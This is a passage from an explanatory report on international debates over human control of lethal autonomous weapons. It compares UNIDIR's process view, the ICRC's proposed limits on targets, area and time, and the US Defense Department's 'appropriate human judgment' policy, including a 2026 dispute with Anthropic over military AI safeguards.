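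In 2020 Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli brought the process view into UNIDIR's work with a study published as an infographic. It sets out human decisions about force at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, with legal considerations for the people who make them. In Ekelhof's NATO example, the North Atlantic Council works at the strategic level, the joint force commander at the operational level and the pilot at the tactical level. The study's main point is that decisions at one level affect those at the others. If political leaders approve a vague category of targets, for instance, staff have to decide what belongs in it, and the pilot acts on their decision. UNIDIR noted that most participants in the debate wanted human control to involve more than a last-moment chance to abort an attack.

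Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarised this study as showing that the human element is "distributed and context dependent". The people involved include political leaders, technology developers, commanders, their advisers and the weapon's operators. UNIDIR also ran table-top exercises, in which experts discussed fictional operations, to find out what determines the right amount of control. According to Spazian and colleagues, the right amount depends on the system's technical characteristics, the doctrine and rules for its use, the operation and its surroundings, the military advantage of autonomy, and the law. A single fixed amount of control would therefore suit some operations badly, but a commander couldn't use this list alone to work out how much control a given operation needs.

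The same 2021 report distinguishes three approaches to defining autonomous weapons, which UNIDIR had identified in a 2017 paper. A technology-centred definition is based on a weapon's technical attributes, such as whether its software learns. A human-centred definition is based on the operator's role, such as whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop. A functional definition lists the tasks the weapon carries out by itself.

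The choice of definition affects which weapons a rule would cover. A definition limited to learning software might not cover a naval gun that follows simple programmed rules and that a sailor can switch off. A functional definition would count the gun as autonomous if it selects and fires at incoming missiles. A human-centred definition would place it in an intermediate category because the sailor can intervene. UNIDIR considered the approaches compatible. Negotiators could first decide what role the operator should have, next identify the tasks in which autonomy might threaten that role, and then list the technical features they want to require or avoid.

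Spazian and colleagues also separate autonomy from intelligence. Autonomy is a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence is its ability to work out the best course of action. A landmine has very little intelligence, but it is autonomous because nobody approves the explosion when someone steps on it. The distinction is useful for the process view because it makes autonomy a human decision. They write that people choose to give machines more autonomy as the machines become more intelligent.

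### What the operator can see and change

No matter how much planners decide, an operator may still need to notice a problem and act on it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) studied interfaces, the hardware and software through which a person and a system interact, such as control panels and touchscreens. An interface lets the operator monitor a weapon, change its settings, deactivate it or take over manually. With a remotely operated system, the operator may know the weapon's surroundings only through the screen.

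Puscas places the interface within a broader set of controls. People can set limits on the weapon itself, restrict where it operates, and supervise or intervene during use. Even if planners have defined the target and area carefully, circumstances can change in ways that "invalidate planning assumptions". An operator with a working interface can then call off the attack.

An interface only provides control if people can use it to achieve what they intend and have had enough training. Puscas argues that both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous and use more machine learning. Operators may trust the system too much, or so little that they disregard sound information. Systems that keep learning after deployment make this worse, because a soldier may have trained with a version that behaved differently. Armies would need new kinds of training to keep operators' expectations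 accurate.

One remedy is to show operators how the software reached its conclusions, for instance on a dashboard that displays part of its reasoning. Puscas supports such efforts but warns that they give operators more to interpret and can compromise human control. Much of her evidence comes from research on automation, including in the vehicle industry, because that field is older than the study of autonomous systems. This research identifies problems that weapons designers should expect but can't establish how often they would occur in combat.

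### A convoy at a canal bridge

In June 2026, UNIDIR published its most detailed attempt to put human control into context, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). It describes fictional military operations for governments to discuss. Nine governments and Microsoft supported it. The compendium appears to be the publication UNIDIR had announced for April under the title *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue for the legal, operational and technological analysis* (2026).

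The compendium grew out of UNIDIR's research in 2024 and 2025 on how states apply IHL to autonomous weapons. Many of the states' disagreements turned out to be older disputes about the law that the weapons had made more visible. States were not ready to agree on one interpretation, but they were interested in practical measures for complying with the law, and discussing concrete situations helped to identify some.

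One volume covers a war between two states, Alpha and Beta, with 29 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Another covers Alpha's conflict with an armed group. Each scenario gives a mission, its targets and several ways autonomous weapons might contribute. Persi Paoli and colleagues don't rank these options or say which would be lawful. Participants add their own country's weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement, then change the conditions to see whether their conclusions still hold.

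The scenario "Attack against high-value convoy" takes place in a farming region with narrow roads, canals and small villages. Some civilians still drive there despite warnings to leave. Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy before it reaches a distribution point. The convoy contains two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries specialised munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha doesn't know which one.

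Alpha plans to attack at a canal bridge, where the convoy will have little room to manoeuvre. It is dark, civilian cars are using the same road, and surveillance keeps losing sight of the convoy. The convoy may disperse into a more populated area if Alpha waits, and thicker cloud is expected within the hour. Alpha's forces may attack only military objectives they have positively identified.

An autonomous weapon might attack the armoured vehicles and military trucks at the bridge, or hunt for the vehicle with the special cargo. It might suppress the armed escort while ground troops attack, or wait over the bridge for vehicles that try to get past. In the favourable version of the scenario, Alpha has identified the special cargo vehicle and there is little civilian traffic. In the adverse version, civilian cars are mixed in with the convoy, the military trucks look like commercial ones, and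 electronic interference produces duplicate tracks. In a third version, reports conflict about the number of vehicles and whether the special cargo is there.

The participants then discuss what the weapon can recognise, whether it can suspend an attack when it encounters civilians, and what happens if Alpha loses contact with it. They also consider whether anyone can confirm, just before the strike, that the proportionality assessment is still valid. For each option, they discuss how much human control the weapon needs when it identifies, selects and engages a target.

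Under the process view, the four options require people to do different things. Planners could decide beforehand to attack armoured vehicles at the bridge and give the weapon a target profile for them. This would be reasonable in the favourable version, where such vehicles are easy to distinguish. Planners can't make the equivalent decision about the special cargo vehicle unless someone has identified it, because a profile of an ordinary lorry would also match civilian lorries. Someone would need new information shortly before the strike and a way to pass a decision to the weapon. If interference makes this impossible, careful planning an hour earlier can't replace it.

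The scenario is useful because it separates these cases, which a phrase such as "human control over the convoy attack" would combine. But the compendium leaves the legal conclusions to its users. Two governments could work through the same exercise and disagree about whether the weapon may attack the military trucks, but they would at least know whether they disagreed about the law, the weapon's accuracy or the acceptable risk to the civilian drivers.

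Persi Paoli and colleagues also explain why recent diplomatic texts refer to both judgement and control. People often understand "human control" as directly operating a weapon, whereas "judgement" covers the wider process, from system design to the decision to use force. Using both terms therefore brings that wider process into the negotiations, but does not settle how much judgement or control a particular strike needs.

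### Whether anyone controls the strike itself

Critics of the process view fear that when control is divided among so many people, nobody may have it when the weapon strikes. Grounded Curiosity's online article *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. On this view, users have to understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and armies may need to design weapons to operate at human speed. Asaro, speaking for ICRAC in 2019, likewise wanted governments to begin with what the human operator must do in the targeting cycle.

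Part of the worry is that each person in a long chain can shift responsibility to another. In UNIDIR's research, Spazian and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to prevent unintended harm does not necessarily rest with one person or body. They add that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could have specifically anticipated, even though everyone knows that autonomous systems sometimes fail.

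In reply, Ekelhof's argument is that militaries already divide decisions about force among many people, and the F-16 pilot shows that adding a person at the end need not add much judgement. An army that divides the work can still give each decision to a named person. Someone validated the compound, someone estimated the civilian harm, and someone had the authority to approve the strike. Distributed control also allows a decision at the last moment when the situation requires one. Ekelhof accepts that meaningful human control could still set the threshold for acceptable conduct, as long as people apply it to the whole process.

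The reply works well for the F-16 because people chose that particular compound and the pilot used the bomb to carry out their decision. With a loitering munition that finds its own target, just as many people may take part, but none of them validates the particular object it strikes.

Distributed control can therefore explain how an army controls a strike, but it does not establish that the army has enough control. To become a standard, the process view would have to specify which decisions people must make, how recent their information must be and who answers for each decision. Article 36 is stricter and requires a new human judgement for each attack. Ekelhof and UNIDIR allow more variation between operations, which makes it easier for a government to claim that its planning was sufficient.

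The process view also depends on people having time to think during the earlier stages. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If 100 analysts each worked an eight-hour shift on this, each target would get about 16 minutes of one analyst's time. Much of the validation that reassured the F-16 pilot would have to be automated or very brief. RUSI recommends clear frameworks for meaningful human control and accountability in automated targeting workflows, which would extend the requirement for human control to software that never releases a weapon.

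## Control through limits on targets, area and time, as the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike. The user can still limit the kinds of object the weapon may strike, the area it searches and the time it spends searching. The ICRC developed this approach with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by staff of both organisations, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) accept UNIDIR's point that many people share control over a strike. But like the critics of the process view, they require control measures that apply when the weapon is in use.

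### Three sets of measures

The report grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts discussed fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Some thought that better technology might one day overcome the weapons' difficulties in complying with IHL and reduce the control users need. Others thought that IHL requires people to judge values and context however capable the machine is. Both groups accepted the same three kinds of measure as a minimum, and Boulanin and colleagues based their account of control on these measures.

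Limits on the weapon cover the types of target it may attack, where and for how long it may search, the effects of its munitions, and what it does when something goes wrong. A commander might give a loitering munition the profile of one model of tank, put a hospital on its no-strike list, and set it to destroy itself if it leaves a particular valley.

Limits on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out, while an army can put up fences and signs. The user can also choose a place with no civilians. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such measures can reduce the risk enough in populated areas.

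Human supervision means that someone watches the weapon and can veto a strike or switch the weapon off, which can require many people. The report cites a formula from researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number needed to run robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of twenty such drones would need 41.

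These measures can partly make up for one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, supervision may fail, so the commander needs a narrower target profile and a reliable self-destruct mechanism. If missiles arrive too fast for an operator to assess each one, the crew has to rely more on keeping other aircraft away. Workshop participants found no combination that suited every situation. Boulanin and colleagues instead proposed a general requirement that users be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular surroundings and exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack.

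The approach draws on civilian engineering. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already combine human supervision, predictability and limits on where the machines operate.

### Two prohibitions and a set of restrictions

The ICRC had asked states since 2015 to agree on limits, and on 12 May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. States would regulate the rest by restricting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, and by requiring effective supervision with a chance to intervene.

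Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* describes the ICRC's position as a significant development, partly because of this structure. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Defense One (2021) that the position combined ideas from campaigners and the US government. He expected the debate to turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable" if states took up the recommendations.

The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 partly defines that term. It says users must understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile and its likely effects where they plan to use it, including how it might malfunction and how it would react to enemy deception. Using the weapon without this knowledge amounts to "blind firing". Some weapons would fail this requirement because of their design. The ICRC thinks this is likely for weapons whose machine-learning software can change how they function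 after activation, and for certain swarms. Other weapons would fail only in particular uses. A commander who activates a camera-guided munition at night without knowing how the camera performs in the dark would break the rule, even if the same munition is predictable by day. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty", so officers and weapon reviewers must still decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

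The paper is also firmer about the remaining weapons than the 2021 text was. In 2021 the ICRC gave limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as warships, as an example of a restriction states might adopt. By 2025 it wanted to allow no other targets. It also explicitly called for a limit on the number of engagements. Its position on supervision is flexible. People must be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", but where this is not feasible, the ICRC would still permit a weapon that can destroy or neutralise itself.

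In August 2026, before the experts' final session in Geneva, the ICRC commented on their draft report in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and asked governments to keep, among other things, its prohibition on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also asked them to add two provisions. One would prohibit developing or using LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The other would restrict LAWS to targets that are military objectives by nature, a restriction that was in the experts' rolling text in May and December 2025 but not in the draft report. The ICRC feared that without such additions the text would merely restate existing law.

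### What a smaller search area changes

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what a limit on area can achieve. A drone searches 50 square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The area contains 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or 100 in total, and the drone wrongly matches 1 civilian vehicle in 200 to its target profile. The expected number of wrong matches is 100 × 1/200 = 0.5. If wrong matches are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

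If the commander cuts the area to 5 square kilometres, the drone encounters only 10 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.05, and the chance of at least one falls to about 5%.

A longer search increases the risk of wrong matches. Suppose traffic replaces all 100 vehicles in the larger area every hour. Over four hours the drone would encounter 400 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches would be 2, and the chance of at least one would be about 87%.

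Real errors often share a cause, such as snow or an enemy trick, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. A drone might work perfectly on 199 missions out of 200, but match every civilian vehicle it sees on the other one because of unusual weather. The average over the larger area would still be 0.5 wrong matches per mission, but all 100 errors would happen on the same mission. Testers could easily miss the problem, because there is about a 78% chance that fifty missions in a row would pass without an error.

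In this version, a smaller area reduces the number of vehicles in danger from 100 to 10, but it doesn't make the bad mission any less likely. A limit on engagements would help more, since a drone with two munitions can destroy at most two vehicles.

The commander also has to trust the error rate. The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. If such interference raised the rate to 1 vehicle in 20, the expected number of wrong matches in the smaller area would return to 0.5, cancelling the benefit of the limit. The same would happen if the 5 square kilometres included a small town with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Because the risk depends on how many civilians the weapon encounters, the ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. That limit would reduce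 the expected number of wrong matches to zero, provided the commander's information was correct and stayed correct.

Even then, the calculation covers only mistaken matches. A drone might correctly identify a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, and the strike would count as a success in these figures.

### Military objectives by nature

Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is one by nature. A hill may be one because of its location, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because soldiers are staying there. In every case, destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time.

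The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel and then returns to purely civilian use. An army may attack the bus while it serves the military, if the other rules allow, but not afterwards. The bus's shape and engine heat stay the same, so a target profile based on them cannot detect the change in its legal status. Someone who activated an autonomous weapon while the bus was carrying military personnel could therefore cause an unlawful strike after it had returned to civilian use.

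This is less likely with military objectives by nature. A tank or a military radar seldom changes its function within a few hours, and it's usually easier to tell from civilian objects. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that is designed to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of one type of military submarine.

The restriction would rule out some attacks that armies want to make. In UNIDIR's convoy scenario, the armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature, but the commercial vehicle carrying the specialised munitions becomes one only through its use. The restriction would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it, although it may be the most important vehicle in the convoy. Alpha would have to identify it and have a person direct a weapon at it. Because civilian cars share the road, the ICRC's limit on situations would also bar autonomous weapons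 from attacking the armoured vehicles.

According to the ICRC, militaries would give up little by accepting the proposed limits, because they already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and generally where there are no civilians. But it warns that militaries are beginning to loosen their current constraints and are investing in offensive loitering munitions. If this continues, governments would have to give up more to accept the limits.

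The restriction on targets also doesn't guarantee that a particular strike is lawful, since an attack on a military radar beside a block of flats may still be disproportionate. The ICRC claims only that this category of target carries a lower risk, and it would add limits on area, time and situation.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for legal as well as ethical reasons. Its legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds and often depends on intentions that sensors cannot read. Sensors might record the same movements whether a civilian steals weapons from a military base for personal gain or to help the enemy. According to the ICRC, a civilian who steals for personal gain remains protected from attack, while one who does it to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and loses that protection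 for as long as the participation lasts.

Surrender raises a similar problem. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises their hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder one. Nor do states agree on a signal that a machine could be built to detect. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC adds that armies using such weapons on a large scale, for example in swarms, might violate the ban on conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors, because the weapons would keep striking soldiers who were already wounded or had surrendered.

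The August 2026 paper also discusses risks beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. The ICRC infers these risks from experience with other weapons and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

The ethical argument partly overlaps with the campaigners' objection that sensors reduce people to data. Boulanin and colleagues add that a soldier may choose not to shoot when the law permits it. An autonomous weapon fires whenever its sensor readings match the target profile, so its user loses the chance to show mercy unless someone is watching and has time to intervene. Programming the weapon to recognise a white flag would not restore that chance, because the weapon could still spare people only in circumstances a programmer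 had foreseen.

There are serious arguments against the ban. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, but this doesn't show that every possible use would be unlawful. An army might, for example, use one to defend a sealed tunnel that only enemy soldiers could enter. Anyone who shares the more optimistic view of technology from the Stockholm workshop could argue that states should set a standard for recognising surrender and prohibit only the weapons that fail it. The ICRC would answer that human behaviour in war varies too much for a general target profile, so a weapon that passed every test could still fail in combat.

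A further difficulty, which also applies to the campaigners' ban, is that attacks on objects can kill the people inside them. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical concern could extend to inhabited vehicles, aircraft and buildings. The ICRC (2021) also quoted its earlier ethics report, which suggested that the risk to human life might limit the use of autonomous weapons against objects too. Treating people and objects differently is therefore easier to defend on legal grounds than on grounds of dignity. A tank's legal status is more stable than a person's, but attacking it still endangers a crew who have as much dignity as anyone else.

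Weapons law already makes this distinction. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and the ICRC took the phrase about "presence, proximity or contact" from the law on mines. The wording would still leave hard cases, such as a munition that targets the shape of a military rifle. The ICRC counts enemy weapons among the military objectives by nature, so a manufacturer could say that the target is an object, but in practice the munition would mostly kill the people carrying the rifles. Negotiators would have to make clear that such a profile "otherwise represents" a person.

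The ICRC thinks the timing favours a ban because states can prohibit a weapon more easily before armies have it, as they did with blinding lasers. Some military powers still refuse to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that human operators decided whether to fire robotic sentry guns, which can detect and track people. A state that used the guns only in this way could accept the ban without changing its practice.

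### Whether limits amount to control

Limits on a weapon clearly help to meet the first part of the 2020 requirement, reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects. It is disputed whether they also meet the second part, human judgement and intent in each specific attack.

The argument for these limits relies on the ICRC's view that users must judge every possible strike before activation. Limits keep the possible strikes few and similar enough for a person to assess. Suppose a commander releases a munition over an area of sea containing only three enemy warships. The commander can consider each ship, conclude that striking any of them would be lawful and useful, and accept all three possible outcomes. Not knowing which ship the munition will hit makes little difference to that judgement.

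Article 36 would answer that the judgement may come too early, as in the example of the barracks. One of the ships might surrender or start rescuing shipwrecked civilians before the munition strikes. Limits make such a change less likely but do not enable anyone to respond if it happens.

Landmines are an awkward precedent for the ICRC's approach. An army can fence a minefield, mark it with signs, and fit the mines with devices that disable them after a time. In 1996 governments wrote such restrictions into a CCW protocol. Most states decided these were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines the following year. The ICRC draws on this history to support its ban on weapons that target people. But it also shows that armies may not keep to limits on area and time, or that the limits may not protect civilians even if armies comply. The ICRC can reply that it proposes stricter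 conditions for the weapons it would not ban, including supervision wherever feasible.

Boulanin and colleagues describe an ethical position that conflicts with this reply. It requires a person to reason about every use of force, which makes autonomous weapons generally unacceptable wherever they endanger people or their property. The possible exceptions are uninhabited military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones. On this view, the commander at sea controls where the weapon may kill and what kind of target it may attack, but has not decided to kill the particular crew that dies.

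The ICRC accepts that, even with these limits, a predictable weapon used only against objects leaves "residual challenges", because the user knows less about the attack than someone who picks the target. The limits give people control over the range of possible strikes. This comes close to control over the strike itself when the possible strikes are nearly identical, as with incoming missiles over an empty sea, but less so as the possible targets and their surroundings become more varied.

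The approach is practical for officers because their orders can state limits on area, time or munitions, and others can check afterwards whether the unit obeyed them. The ICRC has not proposed general figures, but some limits can be expressed as numbers. For example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon that scatters explosive submunitions from its ban only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten of them and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.

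## Appropriate human judgement, the formula of the United States and of states that reject a new standard

The ICRC would tell commanders what kinds of target, area and period they may give an autonomous weapon. The United States leaves those choices to its armed forces. The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires them to design weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued the policy in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department reissued it in January 2023 with the same central requirement.

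The directive doesn't ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). The belief that it does is widespread inside and outside the department, according to Lawfare, a website on national-security law. The directive also doesn't require a person in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

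### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The United States explained its wording in a working paper for the Geneva experts in August 2018. It argued that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, for example by reflexively approving each strike the machine recommends. Article 36 had used a similar example to argue that pressing a button is not meaningful control. The United States concluded that what matters is whether the weapon carries out what the commander and operator intend, and that control was the wrong thing to require.

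A homing missile illustrates the argument. Suppose a ship's crew wants to sink an armed patrol boat anchored near some fishing boats. A sailor could aim an unguided gun by hand and decide on each shot. If half the shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, and the misses follow a normal distribution, the chance that a shell lands within 10 metres is 1 − 2^(−(10/100)²), or about 0.7%. The crew would need about 330 shells for a 90% chance of at least one hit that close, and many of the others could land among the fishing boats. If half of all homing missiles land within 5 metres, the chance that a single missile lands within 10 metres is 1 − 2^(−(10/5)²), or about 94%. The crew has far less control over the missile after launch, but the missile is much more likely to hit what they intended.

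These invented figures assume that the missile's seeker has found the right boat. If a fishing boat drifts into the seeker's view, the missile may hit the wrong boat, however precise it is. The directive addresses this problem in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes "fire and forget" munitions. Their users must rely on tactics that maximise the probability that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator selected.

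The example is persuasive for weapons whose targets a person has picked, but less so for a munition that finds its own target, because its user does not intend to strike a particular object. The United States can answer that a commander may intend to destroy any enemy tank in a certain valley. That answer works if the commander would approve every strike that fits the description, which the ICRC's limits also assume.

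"Judgment" is better for identifying an operator who acts without thinking, while "control", the term Human Rights Watch prefers, is better for identifying one who lacks the power to intervene, such as the commander who could not call off the strike on the barracks.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the 2018 working paper, no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. It can differ between weapons, between land, sea and air, between types of conflict, and between functions of the same weapon. For example, a drone might need no human judgement to navigate but a great deal to choose a target in a town.

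More human involvement can also make an attack worse. If twenty missiles approach a warship within a minute, a sailor who has to approve each interception has three seconds per missile. With no civilians nearby, the approval requirement would endanger the crew without protecting anyone else. A rule lenient enough for the warship would be far too lenient for a drone over a city, so the United States prefers to decide case by case how much human involvement is appropriate.

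Article 36, UNIDIR's researchers and the ICRC also allow the amount of control to vary. The disagreement is about whether some uses should be ruled out in every context.

### Three components that armed forces could accept

Horowitz and Scharre tried to define "meaningful human control" in a way that fits this approach. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive (Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*), and Horowitz later oversaw its revision. In their 2015 primer for CNAS, they argued that a definition should start from how people control existing weapons. A standard that armies have rarely met in any war would do little to show what autonomy changes.

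They proposed three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control its use effectively.

An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not meet the first component. The second becomes harder to meet as a mission covers a larger area or lasts longer. The third includes work done years before an attack, which a test focused on the operator would leave out.

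Unlike Roff and Moyes's list, the components do not include a chance to intervene after launch, and they treat accountability as a consequence of control. A munition with no radio link could therefore meet the definition, as could the bomb in Ekelhof's F-16 example if the pilot may rely on the staff's information about the compound. This makes the definition easier for armed forces to accept, but it does not protect the families who moved into the barracks after the commander had made an informed decision. Like the campaigners' elements, the definition also does not specify its thresholds, in this case how much information is "enough" and how much control is "effective".

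### Which weapons need senior review

The directive implements its general requirement through a procedure that depends on how the weapon selects its target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against one known radar, but autonomous if it searches for any radar of that model.

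Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials. The directive exempts four categories of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that target objects to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
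- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemptions closely follow established practice. The C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, appears to fit the second exemption. A sentry gun that fires at people by itself would not fit any of them, so the officials would have to review it, but they could approve it. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirement of human judgement and pass testing and a legal review.

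The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, cyber capabilities and manually guided munitions. The ICRC, however, counts mines as autonomous weapons.

If a weapon needs review, three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding (operational use).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
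| Human judgement | The design includes what people need to exercise it | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed people to exercise it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Assessment under such conditions, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for new causes of failure |
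| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A munition might be designed to search 200 square kilometres for two hours and attack any radar of a certain model. At the first review, its developers would have to show that it can stay within the area and time its users intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator before continuing. The developers would also have to explain how the design and the plan for using it take account of civilians and other non-targets.

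At the second review, the officials would look for evidence that trained crews understand the munition, receive clear information about its status, and know how to activate and deactivate it. A new review would be needed if the army later substantially changed the munition's algorithms or target types, or moved it from desert to cities.

The directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee the development of minimum thresholds for reliability, but the directive does not require a corresponding threshold for human judgement.

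In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Weapons must still allow for human judgement, but the waiver removes the main procedure for checking this in advance. A legislative provision in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain it.

It is hard to tell how strict the review has been. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. Either way, outsiders had no record of approvals and refusals from the directive's first seven years to show them what "appropriate" ruled out. The department may have conducted reviews since then.

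### A policy under revision

Horowitz called the 2023 reissue "not a major policy change". It clarified which offices were responsible, set up a working group to support the reviews, and tied military AI to the department's ethical principles. These include being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline of 3 September.

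The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. An operator could meet that definition by supervising a weapon that chooses its own targets. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law, but it leaves the content of the new directive to the department.

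Officials had already revised the military's targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts these with current systems, in which a person initiates actions, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

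A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing practice, and the directive does not impose this limit. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the department's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers supervised defensive systems, unless the official meant to exclude older systems that follow simple programmed rules.

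CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed widening the policy to cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike them. The think tank would treat this software as a weapon system even if a separate drone carries the explosive. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so what the department counts as a weapon system affects how much of the targeting process the senior officials would examine.

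### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute with the AI company Anthropic has also drawn attention to what the policy permits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to the association, the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures never before used against a prominent American technology firm.

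The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, so Anthropic's safeguards would have excluded uses that the department's policy could permit. The dispute was therefore about who may set such a limit, and it does not show that the Pentagon had a particular weapon in mind. The term "fully autonomous" is also unclear, because the directive does not define it, and Just Security observed in July that nobody agreed on what even "autonomous weapons" meant.

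The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, interprets the memorandum as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their systems. If agencies apply it that way, suppliers will have little power to insist on a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgement.

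### Other governments' formulas

Several other governments also resist a new international standard, often arguing that existing law is enough, but not all of them use the American wording.

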